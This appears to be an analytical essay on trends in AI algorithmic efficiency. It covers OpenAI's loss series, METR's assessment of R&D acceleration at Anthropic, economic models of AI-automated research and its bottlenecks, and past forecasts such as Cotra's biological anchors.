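A company can make its answers cheaper without improving any algorithm by training a smaller model on more text, but the training then takes more computation. With the exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues found, a model with a quarter of the parameters that would minimize training computation can reach the same loss if it trains on about 11.5 times as much text. Running it takes a quarter of the computation, but training it takes 11.5 / 4, or about 2.9, times as much.

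Better training algorithms make models cheaper to run, but by a smaller factor than they improve training efficiency. If training becomes three times as efficient, a developer can match the old model with a third of the compute. Under the usual split of compute between parameters and text, both shrink by a factor of √3, so running costs fall only 1.7-fold. By the same arithmetic, training efficiency would have to rise ninefold for this effect alone to cut running costs threefold. The price study and the catalogues both give 3× a year, but that match is therefore more a coincidence than a confirmation.

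Better software for serving many customers at once also makes answers cheaper without changing training. Reasoning raises scores without a larger pre-training run, but it makes each answer longer and therefore more expensive.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their tests rose by between 3× and 18× a year, even as each fixed score became cheaper to reach. On GPQA Diamond, they attribute about half of the progress among frontier models to higher spending per question. That estimate comes from the 53 models and prices on the price-performance frontier. Among the seven models that set a new record for accuracy, the trend was the same whether or not the team adjusted for price, so the estimate depends on the sample. Spending had a much smaller effect on AIME and SWE-bench Verified.

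### OpenAI's record of its losses

The laboratories know their own training compute and could publish efficiency rates directly, but none of them does. The most informative series so far comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post in which OpenAI released the measure it has used for years to track pre-training. This measure is the log-perplexity, or loss, on text the model hasn't seen.

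| Model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.1 |

The post associates losses below 0.8 with a leap in mathematical and cybersecurity ability, and its author expects further new abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. The losses are low because the test text is OpenAI's internal codebase, and code is more predictable than prose. The series therefore leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which were trained on little code and would look worse than they were. Losses measured on one company's private code also cannot be compared with losses from the other studies.

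Turning this series into an efficiency rate would require two further numbers. One is the floor of the loss. OpenAI says it doesn't know the floor, and the assumed value makes an enormous difference. With the basic scaling law, the increase in effective compute that takes the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 is

((0.91 − L∞) / (0.76 − L∞))^(1/α)

Gundlach's experiments on small transformers gave α = 0.093. With that exponent, a floor of 0 implies that effective compute rose 7-fold, a floor of 0.5 implies about 130-fold and a floor of 0.6 about 1,200-fold. (The exponent belongs to small models trained on web text, so these figures only illustrate the sensitivity.)

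The physical compute used to train each model is also missing. Without it, we can't tell how much of a rise in effective compute came from better methods. Suppose effective compute did rise 130-fold. If OpenAI used 10 times as much physical compute to train the later model, its methods became 13 times as efficient, but if it used 130 times as much, its methods didn't improve.

The curve falls steeply in 2026. In a footnote, OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and in smaller part to automation, though it adds that AI systems have made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. By OpenAI's account, then, some of the steepening is not a gain in efficiency. The series also omits efficiency gains from post-training, because step-by-step reasoning has made models far more capable without lowering their loss.

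OpenAI published the figures to argue that companies should share such measurements and agree on limits tied to them. If other companies published such measurements on a common text, along with their training compute, outsiders could quickly calculate a rate of algorithmic progress.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR, the non-profit that developed the time-horizon measure, has seen such internal data at one company, Anthropic. The two worked together from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR published the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November.

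METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3× or 3×, a range based on its own judgement. A separate statistical estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests into one scale. AECI rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

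The statistical result depends on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these codenamed models, whose training ended between July and October. Mowshowitz concedes that, with released models alone, one could still argue for a single jump in early 2026 and no lasting change of pace. Anthropic published an earlier estimate of 1.7× in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate is higher because it includes the newer models.

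Infobae reports two further reservations from METR. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement on other tasks. Progress may also have been unusually slow during the baseline period, which would make the recent pace look faster. The second reservation is hard to reconcile with trends in the wider field. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, in three of four capability measures. On Epoch AI's own scale, the faster growth began in about April 2024, so METR's baseline starts at roughly the time the field sped up. Anthropic may not have followed the same pattern, though.

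#### From faster capabilities to efficiency

If capability improves twice as fast while compute grows at the same rate, efficiency must grow more than twice as fast. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises with the logarithm of compute, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Suppose that compute grew fourfold a year throughout and efficiency used to grow threefold, so effective compute grew 12-fold a year. Doubling the pace of capability growth would then require effective compute to grow 12², or 144-fold, a year. With compute still growing fourfold, efficiency would have to grow 36-fold a year.

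With METR's wider range, the same calculation gives about 6× a year for a 1.3× speed-up and more than 400× for a 3× speed-up. The starting values are only examples, though the fourfold growth matches what Epoch AI (2026) reports for Anthropic's compute spending, which includes running models as well as training them. The high results look implausible and may mean the logarithmic relation breaks down. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers could raise scores on similar tasks with much less compute than general pre-training needs. The index would then show a large gain that doesn't carry over to other work, a possibility METR raises.

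METR had data that could settle this. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic shared its historical figures for algorithmic efficiency in pre-training and reinforcement learning, and for data efficiency, inference efficiency and the use of its chips. METR also saw training compute, staff numbers, internal surveys and spending on AI agents, and held about 15 interviews. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

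Hardly any of these figures reached the public. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed the majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely and say which of them depended on redacted evidence. Researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret much of that evidence. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company made the redactions because revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

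Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than usual, and there is some reason to do so. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access and free use of their models. According to Mowshowitz, its staff had also not expected to find so much acceleration. Outside METR, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15× to 1.3× for the year.

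METR also contradicted its host, Anthropic, which had estimated in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that METR used figures from the private version of that report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator. KSL reports that METR concluded the public version understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

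### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR attributes roughly 80 percent of Anthropic's current acceleration to the use of AI in research, according to Infobae, but considers the number very uncertain. If Anthropic is now improving its models twice as fast as before, that share implies it would be improving them about 1.2 times as fast without AI. Most of the help still comes from AI systems that assist human researchers, and few contributions are fully autonomous.

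In a footnote, OpenAI attributes much less of its own acceleration to automation. Both accounts may be right. OpenAI was describing pre-training losses, which in 2026 benefited from research and data centres begun years earlier. METR was describing test scores, which also reflect post-training, and it says that other causes probably played a large part at Anthropic in late 2025. The companies may also differ. Neither company has published the data needed to check how much automation contributed, and no one can run a year-long experiment in which half of a laboratory's staff work without AI.

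The Indian Express reports that in informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because an individual's productivity can differ from the company's. The second reason can reconcile the poll with the measured doubling. If AI made 55 percent of the necessary work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, all the work together would take 0.45 + 0.55 / 12, or about half, of the original time.

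In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how AI tools had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but put the increase in the value of the work at 1.4× to 2×, depending on the question. METR gave tentative reasons to think that even the value estimates were too high. Respondents recalled a gain in value of 1.3× for March 2025 and predicted 2.5× for March 2027.

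Public evidence suggests that AI contributes less to algorithms. The Decoder reports that METR used the NanoGPT speedrun to compare the cost of human and automated research. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, and that most of those hours went into ideas that failed. By March 2026, AI agents had made only small contributions to the contest's 33-fold gain. METR also gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on that month's record. The test gives a lower bound on what AI research agents can do now, because stronger models have appeared since and the tested models started from a record that already reflected almost two years of optimisation.

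Models that have made large gains on tests can also give disappointing results on ordinary work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks its staff had needed to do. None met the standard it sets for an employee, although those two models lead its capabilities index. A single round of tests doesn't measure the rate of improvement, so this result doesn't contradict METR's finding that capabilities are growing faster. But efficiency rates derived from benchmarks describe only the compute needed to reach a benchmark score, and the compute needed to do an employee's job may be falling more slowly.

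## What would have to hold for the gains to continue

The efficiency gains measured so far came while nearly all research inputs were growing quickly: the number of researchers, the chips for experiments, the size of training runs and the supply of good data. Growth in any of these could slow before 2040. Estimating the effect of a slowdown requires a formula that links research inputs to efficiency.

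### Returns to research

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. With A for algorithmic efficiency and R for research effort, it says that

growth rate of A ∝ R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ describes how much faster progress goes when more research happens at once. The exponent β describes how much harder further gains become as efficiency rises. If β is positive and research effort stays constant, efficiency keeps rising but its growth rate falls. Growth is steady only if effort rises fast enough to offset the growing difficulty, which requires λ × (growth of R) = β × (growth of A). Rearranging gives

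r = λ/β = (growth of A) / (growth of R)

where each growth rate is the yearly change in a natural logarithm. This ratio is the returns to research. When cumulative research effort doubles, efficiency rises by a factor of 2^r.

If r is 1.2 and cumulative effort doubles every year, efficiency multiplies by 2^1.2, or 2.3, each year. If cumulative effort grows by 20 percent a year instead, efficiency multiplies by 1.2^1.2, or 1.24. Over fourteen years, the same r gives a gain of about 110,000-fold in the first case and 21-fold in the second.

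Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the observed growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. They assume efficiency triples each year, which roughly matches the eight-month halving time for language models. For research effort, they want a spending-weighted average of the growth in the number of researchers, the compute for experiments, and the compute for running AI models that help with research. Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. They settle on a yearly tripling of effort, so r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

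Both inputs to this ratio are uncertain, and a modest change to either moves r to the other side of 1:

| Efficiency gain per year | r if effort doubles yearly | r if effort triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57× (Patel and Han's small pre-training runs) | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| 3× (the catalogue estimate) | 1.58 | 1.00 |
| 10× (Ho's judgement) | 3.32 | 2.10 |

By this formula, replacing 3× with 10× only doubles published estimates of r, because r depends on logarithms. In the Epoch AI review, however, Ho writes that the change should raise them several-fold.

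The estimate also depends on attributing all the gains to research, although some came from using old inventions in larger training runs. Tom Davidson concedes this in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He writes that algorithms might improve only half as fast if training compute stayed constant, which would halve r. That would reduce Cunningham and colleagues' value to 0.5.

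Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold in 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had risen 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this out because the share was probably still small and their efficiency rate comes from a 2024 study. If effort grew faster but efficiency did not, r is now lower than their estimate.

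Progress can be rapid even if r is below 1, as long as people and companies keep adding research effort. The threshold of 1 matters when AI systems do the research, because higher efficiency then increases research effort.

### If training compute grows more slowly

The experiments on small models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggest how strongly efficiency gains depend on growing budgets. Measured against LSTMs, the efficiency of a fixed series of Transformers rises by 63 percent a year when training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as it has for notable models. If the gain is a power of compute, its exponent is

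ln 1.63 / ln 4.1 ≈ 0.35

If compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, the gain would be 1.5^0.35, or about 15 percent a year. Over fourteen years, it would total 7-fold instead of more than 900-fold. These numbers only illustrate how the gain depends on compute growth, because Gundlach and colleagues measured the gain against a design that developers abandoned years ago.

Training runs can hardly keep growing 4.1× a year until 2040, when they would be about 380 million times larger. Even if chips deliver 30 percent more computation per dollar each year, spending on a run would have to rise about ten million-fold. A run that costs $100 million today would cost about $1,000 trillion, many times the yearly output of the world economy. Cunningham and colleagues describe how revenue from AI might fund some of the growth. Better models bring in more revenue, which buys more chips, which make the models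 better still. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, although they rely on investors for much of their spending. Local opposition is another obstacle. In the United States, it led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Efficiency would improve more slowly if compute budgets stopped growing. James Tillman, in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, compares two figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' work. With historical growth in compute, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, it rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of that 155-fold gain came from the Transformer, so without another invention of that size, progress at constant compute would be far slower.

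Tillman thinks these figures may still understate the role of scale. Gundlach and colleagues count mixture of experts as a constant 2× gain, but he cites two studies with higher estimates, one of 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other of 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both, the advantage grows with compute. He also expects reinforcement learning for reasoning to depend on scale, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reinforce its successes. He found no conclusive measurement of this.

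An extreme case shows what would happen if every improvement needed more compute to be useful. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute. If T is 100 and A is 10, capability is 1,000. Better algorithms can raise it to 10,000, when A reaches 100, but after that no algorithm helps until somebody builds a larger training run. Nobody thinks the real relationship is this rigid. Still, an ordinary forecast that multiplies A by T would predict unlimited gains in the same situation.

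Ho thinks researchers could get around the problem by finding either many improvements that work equally well at any scale or a few that are very powerful at the scale developers have already reached. He suspects that both are hard, since researchers would otherwise have found such improvements already. Their failure to do so is reasonable evidence about what can be found with the effort made so far, but weaker evidence about what a much larger effort could find. Gains from better data may also depend less on scale than gains from architecture do.

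Tillman adds that scale dependence makes past progress a less reliable guide to the future. If each level of compute makes a different set of improvements worthwhile, the improvements that become available at 10²⁸ or 10³² FLOP may bring larger or smaller gains than earlier ones. Progress could therefore be faster after another period of growth in compute, but this argument gives no reason to expect fast progress without that growth.

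### Whether experiments stay affordable

Researchers need compute to test new algorithms as well as to use them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and that the rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If discoveries require ever larger experiments, a shortage of chips would slow research even with plenty of researchers.

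The most direct evidence comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the total computation and hardware speed needed to develop each one. Among innovations that needed significant resources, the requirement doubled every year. But half of the 36 could have been developed with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, or with no more than eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

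The count of 36 gives equal weight to every innovation, but the ablation experiments suggest they are not equally important. If two or three changes provide most of the gain, being able to develop half of the list is a poor guide to how much of the gain would remain. A limit that still allowed the Transformer would have a very different effect from one that ruled it out. Even when researchers can develop an idea in small experiments, they may need larger ones to see its value. Ho points out that training with human feedback and training models to reason would probably have seemed a waste of time on a model the size of GPT-2.

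Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some algorithms might make small models worse and large ones better. A laboratory that screens its ideas on small models would discard these algorithms. Tillman argues that good ideas also become easier to recognise as experiments grow. At today's scale, a badly implemented Transformer might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, which would still be obvious. At a small scale, a flawed implementation could hide the whole advantage.

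If the compute needed for a demanding experiment doubles every year, the number researchers can run depends on how fast the supply of chips grows. With 3.3 times as many chips each year, they can run about 1.65 times as many of these experiments. If the supply grew 1.5-fold, they could run a quarter fewer each year. But part of the doubling may reflect how much compute was available, because researchers with more chips tend to run bigger experiments whether or not they need to. Barnett's trend therefore doesn't establish that ideas will require 16,000 times as much compute in 2040 as they do now.

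Economists usually describe the problem by asking how well researchers can substitute for compute. Suppose the pace of progress depends on experimental compute K and cognitive labour L, both set to 1 today:

pace = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, each input limits what the other can achieve. With ρ = −0.2, the labour term disappears as labour grows without limit, and the pace approaches 0.5^(−5) × K, or 32 times today's. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a ceiling of about 30 times for this value of ρ, even with unlimited superintelligent researchers.

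A ceiling that high would not hinder ordinary progress. It would matter later, because once research effort reached it, that effort could no longer offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements, and efficiency would grow more and more slowly. But nobody knows the value of ρ. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to use changes in the relative prices of labour and experimental compute to estimate how well each replaces the other, but Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies could randomly vary how much labour and compute teams get. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

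### Data better than the best human work

If most recent gains in pre-training came from better text, as Patel and Han's experiments suggest, the trend also depends on whether data can keep improving. Davidson argues that this will become harder. So far, developers have improved their data by drawing on skill that people already have. They filter out poor web pages, pay specialists to demonstrate tasks, and build practice environments from existing software. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for training. Once the data matches the best human work, AI systems would have to create better examples than any person has produced.

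Davidson doesn't expect progress to stop there. Setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it, so reinforcement learning can already produce solutions better than human ones. Developers can also have a model work through a problem in many steps, then train the next model on its best answers. The next model learns to reach such answers in one step. This takes compute, but it doesn't depend on human experts.

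He describes a second obstacle, which he calls a paradigm tax. Current models can work with Transformers because people have written millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs about them. If AI systems invent a replacement, no such material will exist, and a few technical reports will not be enough for models that need many examples to learn. Developers would have to generate a lot of varied text about each new technique, or find algorithms that learn from fewer examples.

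In Forethought's essay, Davidson treats both problems as delays. He suggests that each step might take 50 percent longer, but that progress could still accelerate because early and late steps would be slowed equally. He would be surprised if the two problems together more than doubled the time taken by a rapid, AI-driven burst of progress.

A delay of that size has a large effect on a forecast to 2040. If the time efficiency takes to triple rises from 12 months to 18, the yearly factor falls from 3 to 2.08, and the gain over fourteen years falls from 4.8 million-fold to 28,000-fold. Davidson's example concerns research that AI systems have already taken over, so it is not a prediction for the current trend. But even a one-time slowdown lowers every later value if the rate never recovers.

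His claim that the handicap stays the same is also an assumption. Checking answers is easy in mathematics and much of programming, but much harder for a business plan or the choice of a research direction. If verification becomes harder as models move further beyond human ability, each step would take longer than the last. But Davidson notes that data have been close to the human ceiling in some fields for a while. If software progress in those fields has not slowed, the effect may be small.

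Cunningham and colleagues think better filtering of pre-training text gives a one-time boost, whereas developers may be able to keep expanding the supply of post-training data and automate some of the work. However, Tillman cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that filtering helps less as compute increases, until using all the text works best. If that holds at large scale, some gains that researchers have measured on small models will not carry over to the largest ones.

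Davidson is less worried about the amount of data, because efficiency gains don't depend on having more of it and researchers can reuse one dataset in thousands of experiments. He expects that automated research would eventually produce algorithms that learn from as few examples as people need, since people show that such learning is possible. This solution to the data problem would be an algorithmic advance that nobody has yet made, and he admits that it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language-model training has improved so far. He is unsure whether training from scratch will ever match people, and puts more hope in synthetic data and in models that learn from material in their prompt.

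### More researchers, or AI systems that do research

The number of human researchers cannot keep growing as it has. A company that started with 1,000 researchers and increased that number 2.5-fold a year would employ more than 370 million after fourteen years. Once hiring slows, human effort alone would support only slow gains. With r = 1, a workforce that grows by 20 percent a year raises efficiency by 20 percent a year. Rates like those of the past decade can continue to 2040 only if AI systems do much of the additional work.

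This creates a feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI systems more capable, or let more copies run on the same chips, and those systems then find further improvements. Suppose AI systems do all the research and R is proportional to A. In Jones's model, the growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises over time if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is larger than 1. With r at 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before, and with r at 0.8 it takes more. The assumption that R is proportional to A is generous, though, because a gain in training efficiency reduces the compute needed to run models by a smaller factor.

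#### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop as it works today, with people still doing much of the research. The loop can sustain an acceleration by itself if

r × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures capability on the same kind of scale as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Gaining one point on this index takes about 15 percent more effective compute. With r = 1, raising efficiency by 15 percent takes about 15 percent more research effort. So the loop sustains itself if a model that scores one point higher makes the company's research at least 15 percent more productive.

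They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which over 16 points is a compounded gain of about 9 percent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, which would put the loop further below the threshold.

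The result depends heavily on r. If efficiency grows 10× a year and effort triples, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, so the fourfold productivity gain would be enough. If the true productivity gain is twofold, the figure is about 4 percent per point, which is below the threshold under both assumptions. Two of the nine economists, in a note for METR (2026), call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least certain about how more capable models affect the rate of algorithmic progress.

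The average since early 2025 may also understate the loop's current strength, because each additional point probably helps more than the last. The paper argues, for example, that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. METR later found that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, which is consistent with this argument. But the finding doesn't show that the loop has passed the threshold, because Anthropic has been adding people and chips, and a self-sustaining loop would keep accelerating without more of either.

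*When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. It warns that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

#### Tasks that AI cannot do

AI systems may speed up some parts of research and leave others unchanged. Tadepalli proves a limit for this case. If AI can do a share α of research tasks and people do the rest, then even unlimited compute raises research capacity to at most

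L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is the capacity of the human researchers alone and σ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. With σ = 0.5, automating half of the tasks allows at most a 4-fold increase, automating 90 percent a 100-fold increase, and automating 99 percent a 10,000-fold increase. If tasks cannot make up for one another at all (σ close to 0), the 90 percent case allows only a 10-fold increase. The remaining human tasks therefore matter a great deal, but large gains are possible well before AI can do everything.

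A similar limit applies to the algorithms. Suppose that training consists of two processes with equal costs, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process free would halve the total cost, which would then stop falling until somebody improved the other. Cunningham and colleagues expect bursts of progress followed by stalls like this, because AI is better at work whose results it can check cheaply. Making a program run faster on a chip is one example, but the chip's rated speed limits the gain. Testing a new architecture is slower and more expensive.

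They also distinguish narrow abilities from broad ones. AI systems might become excellent at optimising training code and at research benchmarks without getting much better at judging which ideas to pursue. Efficiency on the measured tasks would then rise quickly while other abilities improved slowly.

#### Dividing the work

Even fully automated research would be hard to divide among an unlimited number of AI researchers. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) starts from a difference between making goods and making discoveries. Twice the workers and machines can make twice as many goods by repeating the same work, but two research teams that make the same discovery have achieved little more than one team would have.

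Trammell considers it implausible that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast, as the usual models assume. Trammell's example is a factory that builds robots. However many engineers join the team, the factory will not be twice as productive ten minutes later, because they have to find, install and test improvements in sequence. In AI research, each step of a training run depends on the one before. More chips allow more runs at once, but they cannot shorten a single run without limit. If each major improvement had to wait for a three-month test of the previous one, there would be time for only 56 rounds in fourteen years. To reach a million-fold gain, each round would have to improve efficiency by 28 percent.

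Coordination is another limit. A million AI researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work, share what they learn and combine their results. Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for whatever makes this possible, such as software that organises teams of AI agents or a simulator that allows many tests at once. Effective research effort is then the smaller of two quantities, the effort available and the effort that existing technology can organise. He considers three cases:

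- If the technology for dividing work improves as fast as research effort grows, the usual models are right.
- If it improves more slowly than effort but faster than the technology under study, progress still accelerates, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

AI systems that do research have some advantages over human researchers. Copies of a model can start with the same knowledge, without each needing years of training, and can exchange code and records. Individual systems could also become more intelligent, which would help even if adding more of them did not. But copies tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

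He mainly argues against runaway growth. Even his third case allows efficiency to rise exponentially until 2040, possibly faster than now. He doesn't measure how well AI research can be divided, but he proposes giving differently sized groups of AI agents the same fixed time to improve NanoGPT training, to see when additional agents mostly duplicate work. The test would have to separate the limits of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem.

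### How near the limits are

The gains can continue only if there are better algorithms left to find. The search could end because of a limit on how well any model can predict text, or a limit on how little computation it takes to reach a given level of performance. The first limit is the irreducible loss in the scaling laws, which is the loss a model would still have if it knew the true probability of every next token.

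Because nobody knows those true probabilities, researchers estimate the irreducible loss by fitting a curve to the losses of real models and finding where it would level off with infinite compute. Hoffmann and colleagues got 1.69, and the replication by Besiroglu and colleagues got 1.8. Other estimates that Gundlach and colleagues collected range from 1.68 to 2.01, partly because the irreducible loss varies with the text.

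These differences are large compared with the loss that remains above the floor. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives Chinchilla a loss of about 1.94, which is 0.25 above a floor of 1.69 but only 0.14 above a floor of 1.8. The fitted floor also depends on how much of a document the model can use. A name that is impossible to guess from the last 128 tokens may be easy to predict from the whole book, so a floor measured with short passages is not a limit for models that use long ones.

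Even a known floor would not stop progress at a particular date. On Hoffmann and colleagues' curve, halving the distance to the floor takes about 90 times as much effective compute, and the loss never quite reaches it. An eight-month halving time would multiply effective compute by two million by 2040, which would shrink Chinchilla's distance from 0.25 to about 0.03. Nobody knows how much more capable models would become as they closed those last few hundredths. Text prediction scores could become almost useless for comparing models that still differed in ability.

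The limit on computation is more relevant to forecasts of compute efficiency, and theory offers even less help with it. After a two-million-fold gain, matching a model that takes 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train with today's methods, about as much as Gopher used, would take 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 48 million parameters on about a billion tokens. At 16 bits per parameter, this model could hold less than 100 megabytes of information. It could not store as many facts as the larger model might, though it could perhaps reason as well or look facts up elsewhere.

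This kind of argument limits how far one can compress knowledge, but it doesn't give a general minimum for training computation, because a developer could use more parameters and fewer tokens, or a method to which the 6ND rule doesn't apply. Proving a minimum, as has been done for sorting, would require an exact definition of the abilities people want from AI, which nobody has. No known theorem gives a minimum amount of computation for learning those abilities that is close enough to current practice to be useful in a forecast.

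## Forecasts that reach toward 2040 and what they assume

Nobody can calculate how much more efficient learning algorithms could become, but anyone who forecasts AI in 2040 from trends in compute has to assume how fast they will improve. Early long-range forecasts took their rates from image recognition, and by later measurements most of those rates were too slow. Newer forecasts start from faster rates, so their results depend more on when the gains slow down and by how much.

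### Rates taken from image recognition

The best-known early forecast is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It estimates when transformative AI might arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 algorithms, using six comparisons with biology that she called anchors. One anchor was the computation done by all animal brains over the course of evolution. She then forecast when somebody could afford that much compute, given cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms. Her median date for transformative AI was 2050.

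According to Hadshar (2023), *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra assumed that the compute needed for a fixed result would halve every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. That is a gain of 1.22× to 1.41× a year. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for ImageNet, or 1.68× a year. She also had a colleague's summary of Grace's six domains, which put the halving time between 13 and 36 months.

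Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes Cotra's reasons for choosing a slower rate. Researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, but they can't directly reduce the compute needed for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Such a model might also need progress on several separate abilities, such as vision, language and movement. She added that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of her model, and that many readers would want to change her numbers.

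She was more explicit about a slowdown in spending. The cost of the largest training run would double about every two years from 2025 to 2040, then more slowly, until it reached 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy. After that it would grow only as fast as the economy, at about 3 percent a year.

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040. The reasons Hadshar quotes include better chips, discounts for large companies, and training software that used about half of a chip's rated speed instead of a third. A commenter on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) asked whether she still assumed that efficiency doubled only every 2.5 years, when Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI and others were reporting a doubling time of about one year.

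From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included questions on some of the same inputs. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. One question was how much training efficiency on ImageNet would have improved over AlexNet by 2024 and by 2030. The superforecasters' median answers imply a halving time of 1.6 years, or 1.54× a year, which is faster than Cotra's rate. Hadshar warns that the two are hard to compare because the superforecasters were predicting six years of progress on one narrow task, while Cotra was predicting 75 years of progress towards a general one.

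The superforecasters expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did, but they expected spending to grow much more slowly. In their forecast, spending on the largest training run doubles every 8.4 years, compared with 2.5 years in Cotra's. From 2024 to 2050, spending would grow about 8.5-fold at their rate and 1,350-fold at hers. When Hadshar put their answers into Cotra's model, the median date moved later, to about 2090. Their spending forecast soon proved too low. They had expected the most expensive run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Epoch AI's estimates had already passed that figure in 2023.

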